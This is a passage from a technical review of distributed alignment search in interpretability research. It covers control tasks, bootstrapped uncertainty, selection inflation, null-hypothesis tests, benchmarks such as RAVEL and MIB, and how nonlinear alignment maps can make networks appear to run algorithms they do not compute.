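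Ming's rotation scored 0.507 with shuffled labels and 0.503 with two random binary variables in place of the real ones. The trained model could still give both answers, which may be why these scores are near 0.50 instead of 0.333. The training loss was 680 for shuffled labels and 77 for the real ones, so the rotation had not memorised the shuffled labels. But it trained for only about 1,900 updates, and its two subspaces had roughly eight free parameters per training example, so a longer run might have memorised more. The control is therefore a fair comparison only for a real run of the same length.

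How the labels are shuffled also matters. In the conjunction table, shuffling them freely among all sixteen pairs would lower the average do-nothing score from 75% to 62.5%, because the shuffled labels match the base's answer less often. This would make the control harder than the real task for an irrelevant reason. Shuffling only among pairs whose base has the same ordinary answer keeps the do-nothing score at exactly 75%.

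Shuffled labels may be too hard to fit. In a real experiment, each source has one value of the variable, which affects every pair containing that source. Shuffling destroys this regularity, so a rotation that fails on shuffled labels may still be able to memorise an arbitrary value for every input. A control task tests directly whether it can.

### Control tasks

Control tasks come from research on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random tags, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang called this difference selectivity.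 Although the two probes scored almost the same on real tags, their scores were very different evidence about the activations.

The same idea works for interchange interventions. A researcher with 100 inputs can toss a coin for each one and use the result as its fixed value of a pretend variable. The high-level causal model then supplies labels as usual, with the pretend variable in place of the real one. IIA on pairs of training inputs measures how well the rotation memorises arbitrary values. No rotation can predict the coin tosses for new inputs, so a control score clearly above chance on an input-disjoint split is evidence of a leak.

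Arora and colleagues adapted the idea differently, keeping the grammatical distinction but replacing the answers with arbitrary words. For example, where the model should continue with "he" or "she", the control task's answers were "dog" and "give". They subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one.

| Method (billion-parameter model) | Effect on the real task | Selectivity |
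|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between class averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had nearly three times the probe's effect but lower selectivity. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage came from its access to the model's outputs during its own training. They also found that DAS had an effect at every checkpoint of this model, including the one before the model had been trained. These rotations used a single direction, so a small k doesn't by itself prevent this.

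In a network that can only output the numbers 0 to 4, the equivalent is to add 1 to every counterfactual label, modulo 5. A subspace that holds exactly S would score zero on these labels, because swapping it always gives the unshifted sum. If DAS can find another subspace that scores highly on new inputs, it can also steer the network towards answers the hypothesis doesn't predict.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve Hewitt and Liang's task for every word in its training set, which makes the task a questionable test of a probe's complexity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a random model. Memorisation therefore depends on both the probe and how easily the activations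 distinguish the inputs. The same probably applies to rotations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a standard baseline, and they are useful for that purpose, but subtracting the control score doesn't give a measure of only what the network computes.

### Wrong but plausible variables

All of these controls use targets that nobody considers plausible. Ming acknowledges this limitation and suggests testing more plausible wrong models. A rival hypothesis can score far above shuffled labels because it shares some information with the real variable.

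In the original DAS experiments, the scores of rival variables differed widely between tasks. For hierarchical equality, the training IIA for the identity of the first object was between 49% and 55% at every layer and size, so the experiment clearly separated this rival from the equality relations. In the sentence-inference task, the variable for the relation between two words reached 100% at layer 9, but the identity of one of the words reached 93–96%. Either hypothesis would have looked convincing compared with a shuffled-label control. The supposed relation turned out to consist of representations of the two words, so the rival was closer to the truth than the small gap suggests.

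The most useful test pairs are those on which the rival algorithms give different labels. If two algorithms agree on 90% of pairs, a subspace that perfectly matches one will score at least 90% for the other. Reporting IIA on the remaining 10% shows which algorithm the network's outputs match.

Wu and colleagues also trained rotations at the position just before the amount, where the model had processed the bounds but could not yet have computed whether the amount exceeded one. A high score there would have suggested that something was wrong. Many small experiments allow a similar check, provided the network processes its input in order.

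### Resampling inputs instead of pairs

The uncertainty in a test score depends on how many inputs the researcher held out. Twenty inputs form 380 ordered pairs, but these are not 380 independent trials. If the subspace misrepresents one input, every pair that takes its value from that input may fail.

Suppose two of the twenty inputs fail whenever they are the source, and everything else works. Each is the source in 19 pairs, so 38 of the 380 pairs fail and the IIA is 90%. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87–93%, which is far too narrow because the data contain only twenty sources, eighteen good and two bad. A standard 95% interval for 18 out of 20 runs from 68% to 99%.

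Bootstrapping over inputs takes this into account:

1. Draw twenty inputs at random from the twenty test inputs, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Form all ordered pairs of the drawn inputs, leaving out any pair of an input with itself or its own copy.
3. Calculate the IIA on these pairs from the saved results.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

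In the example, this gives roughly 75–100%. It requires no new network runs, because the researcher already has the result for every pair. To compare the rotation with a control, the researcher should score both on the same drawn inputs each time and compute the interval for the difference between their scores. The interval for changed pairs is often the widest because there are fewer of them. With a do-nothing score of 75%, only about 95 of the 380 pairs should change.

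The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty at a perfect score, because every resample also scores 100%. But we can still bound the failure rate. If a fraction f of all inputs were bad sources, the chance of drawing twenty good ones would be (1 − f)²⁰, which falls below 5% once f exceeds about 14%. A perfect result on twenty inputs therefore can't exclude a failure rate of 10%. With 380 independent inputs, the 14% limit would fall to 0.8%.

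Resampling the test inputs leaves out two other sources of variation. Another seed or other training inputs might have produced a different rotation, and another training run might have produced a network that uses a different algorithm. The IIAs for Ming's three seeds differed by up to eight points, which may reflect differences in the fine-tuned models as well as in the rotations. Reporting each seed's score shows this variation, while reporting only an interval around the best seed's score does not.

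### The best of 54 runs

Choosing the best score from many runs inflates it, even when the network doesn't contain the causal variable. In the hierarchical equality experiment, Geiger and colleagues used two widths with three intervention sizes each, three layers and three seeds, for a total of 54 runs per high-level causal model. They reported the best seed for each combination of width, intervention size and layer, and readers naturally focus on the best combination.

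Suppose all 54 rotations are useless, so each would score 50% on an unlimited number of pairs. On a finite test set, their scores will vary around 50% by chance. If they vary independently, the best of the 54 will on average score as follows.

| Independent test cases | Typical variation of one score | Average best of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 75% |
| 100 | 5 points | 61% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 56% |
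| 19,200 | 0.4 points | 51% |

Geiger and colleagues had 19,200 test pairs and an unlimited supply of objects, so selection on that set could hardly have inflated their results. The first row is closer to a small experiment with twenty held-out inputs. Picking the luckiest run could by itself produce a score of 75% there. The inflation is smaller if the runs share mistakes, as checkpoints of one run do.

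The control runs have to go through the same selection as the real runs. If the researcher reports the best of 54 real runs, they should compare it with the best of 54 control runs, not the average. Choosing the run on validation inputs avoids this extra work.

### Explicit null hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should test their findings against an explicit null hypothesis, which is a specified system that lacks the computation in question. It also notes that papers usually report IIA as a single number,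 without uncertainty.

The proposed test starts with B null systems, such as copies of the network with different random weights. The researcher applies the whole method to each and compares its score with the real one:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

If all twenty null systems score lower than the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches the real score, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the test valid for any number of null systems, B, so having few of them makes the test less precise but not misleading.

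The choice of null can change the conclusion. One of the paper's experiments trained probes on BERT and on 100 randomly initialised copies of it to detect whether film reviews were positive. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes detected parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. The paper points out that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the individual words, and the random copies show how much of it survives without any learning.

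These were probing experiments, and the paper doesn't run the test on DAS. Doing so would take a moderate amount of time on a small task. Geiger and colleagues report about 500 seconds for one hierarchical equality alignment, so twenty null runs at a fixed layer and size would take under three hours. Repeating the full search of 54 runs on twenty null systems would take about six days, which is another reason to choose the layer and size on validation inputs first.

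No fixed percentage is high enough for every task. A reasonable minimum is for IIA on changed pairs to exceed the best matched control's IIA by more than the uncertainty in the difference, and for IIA on unchanged pairs to stay close to the network's ordinary accuracy. An IIA of 90% may fail with twenty test inputs, while 80% may pass with several hundred. A small p-value can't replace this comparison, because with enough test inputs even a two-point advantage over a random network becomes statistically significant.

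*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls beating a random network "a low bar". This test can show that a score would be unlikely without a learned computation, but two incompatible algorithms may both pass it on the same network. Deciding between the algorithms requires interventions for which they predict different answers.

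## How have published alignments fared on unseen inputs?

The best-known DAS scores come from training pairs. Later studies tested alignments on new entities, new wording and new answer formats, and the results were much more mixed.

### The scores in the founding paper

Geiger and colleagues tested each hypothesis about hierarchical equality with six combinations of layer width and intervention size. The table gives the range of IIAs across the six. In the last two rows, both relations are aligned with individual neurons instead of rotated coordinates.

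| Hypothesis and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations, DAS | 88–100% | 51–67% | 49–53% |
| Left equality only, DAS | 85–99% | 54–65% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 49–52% | 52–55% | 50–52% |
| Both relations, search over neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Both relations, rotation rounded to neurons | 73% | 56% | 48% |

The neuron search slid a window along the layer, matched each variable with a block of adjacent neurons and kept the best match. The rounding method started from the learned rotation and replaced each rotated coordinate with the neuron that contributed most to it. Rounding scored 73% in the first layer, so the search's 60% isn't the most that individual neurons can achieve. Both scores are far below 100%, which supports the case for rotating.

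All the DAS scores are the best of three seeds on training data, according to the captions. The appendix describes 19,200 test pairs, but the main results don't include a separate score for them.

For hierarchical equality, this hardly matters. As a rule of thumb, when examples greatly outnumber free parameters, the average loss on new examples exceeds the training loss by about the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 64 free parameters and 640,000 pairs, that is 0.0001, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing between two answers. The row for the first object is more direct evidence, because those rotations had as many pairs and free parameters as the others but their score stayed near 50%. If a rotation could memorise 640,000 pairs, that score would have risen too.

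In the language experiment, each input is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The first entails the second because a taxi is a kind of car. A negation reverses the answer, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The hypothesised algorithm therefore has two variables, the relation between the two words and the presence of a negation. Geiger and colleagues looked for these variables in BERT after fine-tuning it to perfect accuracy on the task.

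| Hypothesis, DAS | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word relation | 65–67% | 96–100% | 86–92% |
| Word relation only | 88–91% | 100% | 97–100% |
| Identity of one word | 88–89% | 93–96% | 88–93% |

These are also training scores, and the rotations had more free parameters than training pairs, even with 24,000 pairs for the hypothesis with two variables. The table doesn't rule out memorisation, because no hypothesis stayed near chance as the first object did for hierarchical equality. The main results also omit scores on the test sets, which had 1,000 or 1,920 pairs. The neuron search can't serve as a comparison because all nine of its scores are identical to those for hierarchical equality, which is very unlikely for two different networks and is probably a copying error.

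### Splitting a subspace with a second rotation

A subspace that stores the two words separately would score as well as one that stores only their relation, even on held-out pairs.

Geiger and colleagues tested for this by freezing the first rotation and training a second one on only the k coordinates that the first had selected. They trained it to make half of those coordinates behave like the identity of a single word. Suppose the base compares "taxi" with "car" and the source has "minicab" as its second word. If the subspace stores the words separately, replacing that half with its values from the source should make BERT compare "taxi" with "minicab" and stop answering that the first sentence entails the second. If the subspace stores only the relation between the words, replacing any half should not have this effect.

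The second rotation reached 97–98% in BERT's layer 9, but the corresponding search for the first object reached only 50–51% in the first layer of the equality network. Geiger and colleagues therefore called BERT's apparent word relation a "data structure" holding two words.

The BERT scores are again training scores, but memorisation by the second rotation probably doesn't explain them. When the first subspace had 64 coordinates and the second rotation selected 32 of them, that rotation had 32 × 32 = 1,024 free parameters for 10,000 pairs and still reached 97%.

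The second rotation also did better than the direct search for the same word. With 64 coordinates, the direct search through all 768 dimensions reached 94%, while the search inside the relation's subspace reached 97%. With 128 coordinates, the scores were 93% and 97%. The direct search could have found any subspace that the narrower search found, so it must have missed the best solution. A DAS score of 93% is therefore better read as a lower limit on what the best subspace can achieve than as a measurement of how well the network represents the variable.

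Failing to split a subspace is weaker evidence than succeeding. The equality result is fairly convincing because the layer was small, the data were plentiful, and the direct search for the first object also failed. However, it rules out only representations that a linear map can separate.

### New entities and new wording

Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL to test whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity from the others. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and each kind has four to six attributes. A city's attributes include its country, continent and language.

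Suppose a researcher has found a subspace for "continent". The base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". After the swap, the model should answer "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French". RAVEL scores these requirements separately. Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and Iso is the share that leave other attributes alone. The overall score is their average:

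Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The benchmark has two splits. One divides the entities 50/25/25 into training, development and test sets but uses the same sentence templates in all three. The other divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three. These are the overall scores for Llama2-7B.

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
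| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder (many sparsely active features) | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarially trained linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Learned mask over neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| The same mask, multi-task | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The multi-task methods train on both requirements, while ordinary DAS trains only on changing the target. Multi-task DAS scores highest in both columns, but the scale is misleading because a swap that does nothing scores about 50%. For the size of physical objects, for example, the neuron mask had almost no effect on new entities, with a Cause of 2% and an Iso of 98%, and still averaged 50%. Ordinary DAS is therefore only about seven points better than no intervention, and the first two methods in the table are worse.

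The average also doesn't show how much harder new entities are. The scores below average Huang and colleagues' detailed results over the five kinds of entity.

| Method and test | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, new templates | 63.5% | 51.1% | 57.3% |
| DAS, new entities | 47.7% | 65.2% | 56.5% |
| Multi-task DAS, new templates | 48.2% | 83.0% | 65.6% |
| Multi-task DAS, new entities | 32.5% | 87.8% | 60.1% |

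DAS has almost the same overall score on new entities as on new wording, but its Cause score, which measures whether the subspace carries the attribute, is 16 points lower on new entities. Its Iso score is higher there, probably because a swap that transfers less also disturbs less. Someone who saw only the overall score would therefore miss that DAS generalises less well to new entities on Cause.

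The results for verbs show why both Cause and Iso are necessary. For the past tense of new verbs, ordinary DAS had a Cause of 92.0% but an Iso of only 11.9%. The subspace did generalise to held-out verbs, but it apparently represented the whole verb, so the swap copied nearly everything about it, including its definition and pronunciation. When multi-task training penalised this copying, Iso rose to 88.4% and Cause fell to 1.2%.

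Linear probes at layer 7 of the same model recovered all 23 attributes with 99–100% accuracy in new templates, but for new entities, accuracy was 78% for a city's country, 18% for its latitude and zero for a verb's past tense. A probe can learn each familiar entity's value separately, but it can't do this for a new verb, whose past tense never appeared as a label in training. Testing only on new templates therefore does little to show whether a method has found the attribute or only learned to recognise the entities.

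Even the entity split has two limits. Multi-task DAS trains on the same other attributes that Iso later tests, so a good Iso score doesn't show that intervening on the subspace would leave attributes outside the benchmark unchanged. The test entities are also new only to the rotation, which puts these tests in the cell of the two-by-two table where the input is familiar to the network but new to the rotation. Llama2-7B could answer only because it had learned the entities' attributes in its own training, and Huang and colleagues selected the entities and templates on which it was most accurate.

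### A shared benchmark

*MIB* compares methods on the same tasks, with fixed base-source pairs. The tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions and indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Each task has a training set and a validation set for tuning, as well as the public and private test sets described earlier. The private set for indirect object identification contains new entities as well as new sentences.

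For the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the label at that position. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* gives an example that separates these two steps. In the base input, the options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. In the source input, they are labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer "A", the fourth label in the base. Replacing the base's answer with the source's should make it answer "D".

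The next table gives the mean IIA over layers for the position variable, with the best layer in brackets. The last row comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, the newest comparison on these tasks, which also restates the benchmark's earlier results. It covers Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

| Method | Science, Gemma | Science, Llama | Colours, Gemma | Colours, Llama | Colours, Qwen |
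|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 33 (33) |
| Whole activation vector | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) |
| Mask over neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | not tested |
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) |
| Programmable interventions | 71 (89) | 80 (92) | 76 (92) | 80 (91) | 75 (100) |

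The random subspace probably scores 33% because it has almost no effect. *MIB* uses three kinds of source input, which differ from the base in the position of the correct option, the labels or both. When only the labels differ, the position is the same, so the counterfactual label is the base's ordinary answer. If the three kinds count equally, an intervention that changes nothing is therefore correct a third of the time.

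DAS scores well above this and above every other method in the original benchmark, but its advantage over copying the whole vector depends on the layer. At the best layer for Qwen, copying the whole vector gets 99%, so the learned subspace adds almost nothing. In the other four columns, it adds 12 to 23 points at the best layer. It adds more in the averages over layers, where the position and the final answer are more often present together. *MIB* also found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons, and in this table they are worse.

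Small differences between the last two rows mean little. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that one evaluation pair changes the score by 0.8 percentage points at one site for Gemma on the colour questions, which implies a test of only about 125 pairs. The scores in the table also come from single seeds. Results are much weaker for the carry variable in two-digit addition, which a later section examines.

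### Finding the inputs on which an alignment works

An IIA of 78% could mean an alignment is slightly wrong everywhere, or right on some inputs and useless on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* tries to distinguish these cases. The method discards inputs that the network gets wrong, then runs every swap among the remaining inputs. It connects two inputs if the swap gives the predicted label in both directions, then searches for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

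Its toy task uses six tokens and three comparisons between them, which can be called a, b and c. The correct answer is the truth value of

(a and b) or c

where each comparison is true about half the time. The paper fine-tuned GPT-2 small to 99.7% accuracy on this task. The size of the training set is unclear, since the main text gives 20,000 examples and the appendix 2,048. DAS then searched for the final answer and found it with an IIA of about 78% at a location early in the computation.

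We can explain the 78% by supposing that this location holds only c. After a swap, the network would output "(the base's a and b) or the source's c". The hypothesis predicts the source's whole answer instead. The two agree whenever the source's c is true, which is half the time. When c is false, they agree only if "a and b" has the same value in both inputs. That conjunction is true for a quarter of inputs, so two inputs share its value with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 62.5%. The expected IIA is

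0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 81%

which is close to the observed score. A separate DAS search did find c at this location. The wrong hypothesis scored well because the final answer and c usually have the same value.

The grouping procedure led to the same diagnosis without being given it in advance. In the large group, "a and b" was always false, so the final answer depended only on c. In the remaining inputs, "a and b" was always true. The paper then added "a and b" as a variable, repeated the procedure and found that this variable split into a and b. The paper concluded that the network computes (a and b) or c, rather than the equivalent formula (a or c) and (b or c).

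The evidence for the diagnosis is that swaps between the groups fail in the way we would expect if a variable were missing. The high IIA within each group adds little support. For the large group, it is guaranteed, because the search selected inputs whose swaps succeeded. For the other group, the final answer is always true, so making no swap would also score 100%.

The last step is to train a classifier to predict an input's group from its features, which tests whether the groups describe anything beyond the sampled inputs. On the toy task, one classifier used the true values of a, b and c, and another used the network's internal features. The paper reports that both predicted the groups of unseen inputs with high accuracy and largely agreed with each other, but it gives no accuracy figure.

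In a second task, Gemma-2 2B reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the relevant statement. Swapping the whole activation vector worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs, mostly when the relevant statements were near the beginning or end of the list. IIA was 90% on inputs selected by a rule that kept the first three positions and the last one, and 98% on inputs selected by a classifier based on internal features. Selecting inputs by their features gives better evidence than the original groups, which were selected by the success of their swaps.

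The third task again uses RAVEL and the language spoken in a city. Multi-task DAS on Llama-3.1 8B reached a held-out IIA of 14.3%. Grouping the inputs produced one set dominated by English-speaking cities and another dominated by Spanish-speaking ones, both with an IIA of about 98%, and a classifier predicted the groups with 90% accuracy. But when both cities are English-speaking, the correct answer after the swap is still "English", so an intervention that changes nothing would also score as correct. The 98% therefore gives no evidence that the subspace carries the language. The paper also concludes that the alignment fails between languages, and the 14.3% is the better summary of how well it works.

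### What the 94.8% measures

DAS needs a high-level causal model to compute each counterfactual label. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* replaces that model with a list of possible answers and a rule for choosing which one a swap should produce. For a multiple-choice question, the list contains the base input's four labels, and the rule chooses the label at the position of the source's answer. The method gets that position from the network's own answer probabilities, so it needs no correct answers for training.

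The headline figure of 94.8% is for a different operation, which uses no source input. The researcher requests an answer directly, such as the label of the third option. A small learned controller compares this request with the network's current answer probabilities and calculates a change to the subspace coordinates. The figure is the share of held-out requests for which the network then gave the requested answer, on the colour questions at layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B.

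This measures how well a researcher can steer the network through the subspace. It isn't an IIA, since nothing has been interchanged, and it is weaker evidence that the network itself uses the subspace. The paper's comparisons show why, since the same kind of controller reached 81.7% in a DAS subspace and 83.9% in one made of principal components, which are chosen without reference to the variable. Part of the new method's advantage also comes from training its subspace and controller together, while the other subspaces were fixed before their controllers were trained.

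The same figure, 94.8%, also comes from a separate experiment on science questions, where it does measure interchange. It is the share of 589 held-out pairs on which the swap made the network give the source's answer. On the 111 pairs where the source's answer was wrong, the network gave that answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on correct answers. This is useful evidence because a subspace that only pushed the network towards correct answers would do badly on those pairs.

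The paper's hardest test of generalisation changes the labels of the options without retraining the subspace. With lowercase letters in both inputs, every learned subspace scored 100%. When only the source used digits, swaps worked on 92.4–95.8% of pairs. When the base used digits, they worked on only 45.3–49.3%, although the network answered 95% of such questions correctly. DAS with the same training budget showed the same asymmetry, which an average over the two directions would have hidden. The subspace evidently picks up the position from unfamiliar sources, but the network doesn't rely on the subspace alone when the base has digits.

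### Which generalisation claims the tests support

The studies tested different kinds of novelty, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another.

| Study and test | What was new | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, hierarchical equality | Nothing formally, but the objects were random vectors and the pairs far outnumbered the parameters | The subspace works for objects of the same kind |
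| Geiger and colleagues, sentence inference | Nothing in the main results | The rotation fits its training pairs |
| Huang and colleagues, entity split | Entities, in familiar templates | The subspace carries the attribute for entities that did not shape it |
| Huang and colleagues, template split | Templates, with familiar entities | The subspace isn't tied to one wording |
| *MIB*, private set for indirect objects | Names and objects | The alignment isn't tied to particular names |
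| *Bucketing the Good Apples*, classifiers | Inputs whose group the classifier must predict | Features of an input predict whether the alignment works on it |
| *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, requests | Requests for a chosen answer | A researcher can steer the network through the subspace |
| *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, new labels | The format of the answers | The subspace has the same role in another format |

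RAVEL's two splits are the most informative pair because they use the same model, methods and attributes. But neither split changes both the entities and the templates, so a good score on each wouldn't show that the subspace works for a new entity in a new sentence. The digit test is a reason not to assume that it does, because the subspace worked when the source had a new format but failed about half the time when the base had that format.

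Of these tasks, only hierarchical equality used inputs that were clearly new to both the network and the rotation. A language model may have been trained on text about any of the cities or science facts. A small synthetic experiment can use test inputs that are new to both the network and the rotation, and can add the separate Cause and Iso scores that the original experiment lacked.

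## Do held-out scores still mean anything when the map is nonlinear?

An alignment map can be any invertible function, although DAS uses a rotation. A researcher might want a more flexible map, because a network could store a variable in a form that no linear subspace captures. But a map with enough freedom can make almost any network appear to run almost any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a result of this kind, then tests how often it happens with maps trained on real data.

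### An alignment built by hand

The Boolean conjunction network, which answers true only if both inputs are 1, is small enough that one can build such a map without training. An odd algorithm for the same task computes a variable U, which is true if the two inputs are equal, and then outputs "U and the first input". This gives the right answer on all four input combinations. The network itself only computes a sum and compares it with a threshold, without computing whether the inputs are equal.

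Suppose we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and the map sends the hidden vector of input n to the point (n, n). Replacing the first coordinate of base n with that of source m gives the point (m, n). If m and n differ, no ordinary input produces this point, so we can choose a hidden vector that gives the counterfactual label and have the map send it to (m, n).

For example, take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. The source's inputs are equal, so U becomes true and the counterfactual label is true. The swap produces the point (1, 3). We let this point stand for the hidden vector with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, whose total is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the network outputs true. Of the twelve mixed points, three need a hidden vector that gives "true" and nine need one that gives "false". There are infinitely many of both, so each point can have a different vector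 and the map stays invertible. IIA is therefore 100% on all sixteen pairs, even though the network never computes U.

No rotation can do this, because the change a DAS swap makes to the base depends only on the difference between the source and base activations. That difference is the same for base (1, 0) with source (0, 0) as for base (1, 1) with source (0, 1). But the swap has to raise the total from −0.52 to above zero for the first pair and lower it from 0.08 to zero or below for the second. The same change can't do both, so every rotation fails on at least one of these pairs.

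### The theorem and its five assumptions

The theorem extends this construction to any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions. Some invertible map at each layer then gives an IIA of 100% on the interventions used in DAS, which copy only values that the network takes on real inputs or after earlier interventions of the same kind.

| Assumption | Meaning | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
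| Countable inputs | Someone could write the inputs in a list, even an endless one | Inputs made of real numbers |
| Injective layers | Two different inputs never produce the same activations at a layer | Narrow layers, or units that output zero for many inputs |
| Reachable answers | At every layer, each answer has some activation vector that produces it without a tie | Language models that can't output every word in their vocabulary |
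| Matching order | The network has a coordinate for each variable, in the order the algorithm computes them, and a spare one in each layer | Networks too small for the algorithm |
| Task solved | The network gives the right answer on every input | Untrained networks |

The proof uses each condition. Because the inputs form a list, the map can give each one its own number and write that number into every coordinate, as with the numbers 1 to 4 above. Injectivity guarantees that the activations contain enough information to do this. After a swap, the swapped coordinate identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base, and together they determine the counterfactual label. The map must then send this combination of numbers to an activation vector that produces the label. If one such vector exists, all vectors close enough to it also produce the label, because a small enough change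 to the activations doesn't flip a clear answer. There are enough of these vectors to give every combination its own.

The last assumption is about runs without a swap. Applying the map and then its inverse returns the original activations, so the map can't correct the network's ordinary answers.

Injectivity is a fairly mild requirement. The researchers prove that a transformer with random weights is injective with probability one, if its activations are exact real numbers. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through their hierarchical equality network, repeated this with ten seeds, and found no two inputs with identical activations.

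The paper calls the construction "a form of extreme overfitting" because it requires complete knowledge of the activations and of how the later layers respond to them. In the hand-built example, the choice for the point (1, 3) gives no information about the right choice for (2, 3). With 100 inputs, there would be 9,900 such choices. One more input would add 200, and the existing choices wouldn't help in making them. The theorem therefore guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent could learn it from a limited number of pairs or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Held-out IIA is still informative because it measures how well a map learned from limited pairs works on new inputs.

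### Flexible maps on hierarchical equality

The experiments compared three kinds of map on a three-layer network with sixteen activations per layer. The identity map keeps the individual neurons, and a greedy search adds them to each variable one at a time. DAS uses the second kind, an orthogonal map. The third is a reversible network, which splits the activation vector into two parts and repeatedly adds a learned function of one part to the other. Subtracting the same functions in reverse order undoes this, so the map is invertible however complicated the functions are. The main version of the reversible network had ten layers.

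The researchers scored all three maps on 10,000 held-out interventions. The identity map generally did worst. With the orthogonal map, the two equality relations were easy to find in the first layer and much harder to find in the third, as in the original DAS experiments. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Someone using the orthogonal map would conclude that the third layer no longer holds the relations in a form that can be swapped, but would find no evidence for this with the reversible network.

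A complex nonlinear map also removes most of the difference between trained and untrained networks. On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the hypothesis with both relations, in the best of five seeds at the first layer with k = 8. Leaving the base unchanged would score about 50%.

The map probably reached 80% by computing the relations itself. It can't have done so by memorising pairs, because the held-out objects were new to it. The first layer of a random network still encodes the four objects, only scrambled. A reversible network can compare them before the swap and select a suitable activation vector after it. This would work on new objects for the same reason an ordinary trained classifier does, so an input-disjoint split can't detect it.

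Even so, the flexible map could not align the identity of the first object. IIA for it stayed near 50%, although a perfect map should exist in principle. The distances between activation vectors may explain why. In the first layer, the closest vectors with the same values for both relations were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest with different values were about 0.011 apart, or nineteen times as far. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The trained network had pushed together inputs that differed only in which objects they contained, so a map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object. Earlier in training, flexible maps found some alignment for it, especially in the third layer, but this faded. Held-out IIA with a nonlinear map therefore still depends partly on how hard the network has made it to recover a variable.

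### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

A more direct test is to build a network whose algorithm is known and see whether the score identifies it. The researchers did this with a task that has three equality relations between objects, which can be called p, q and r. The correct answer is the truth value of

(p and q) or (q and r)

which is equivalent to q and (p or r). These formulas suggest two algorithms. "And-Or-And" computes "p and q" and "q and r", then combines them with "or". "And-Or" computes q and "p or r", then combines them with "and".

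The researchers trained one network to hold the variables of And-Or-And in fixed neurons of its second layer, and another to hold those of And-Or. During training, they ran interchange interventions and adjusted each network's weights instead of a map. Both networks ended with over 99.9% task accuracy. The researchers then froze them and searched for both algorithms in each network. The table gives the approximate IIA at the second layer.

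| Algorithm built into the network | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Orthogonal | 100% | 75% |
| And-Or-And | Reversible network | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| And-Or | Orthogonal | 65% | 100% |
| And-Or | Reversible network | 100% | 100% |

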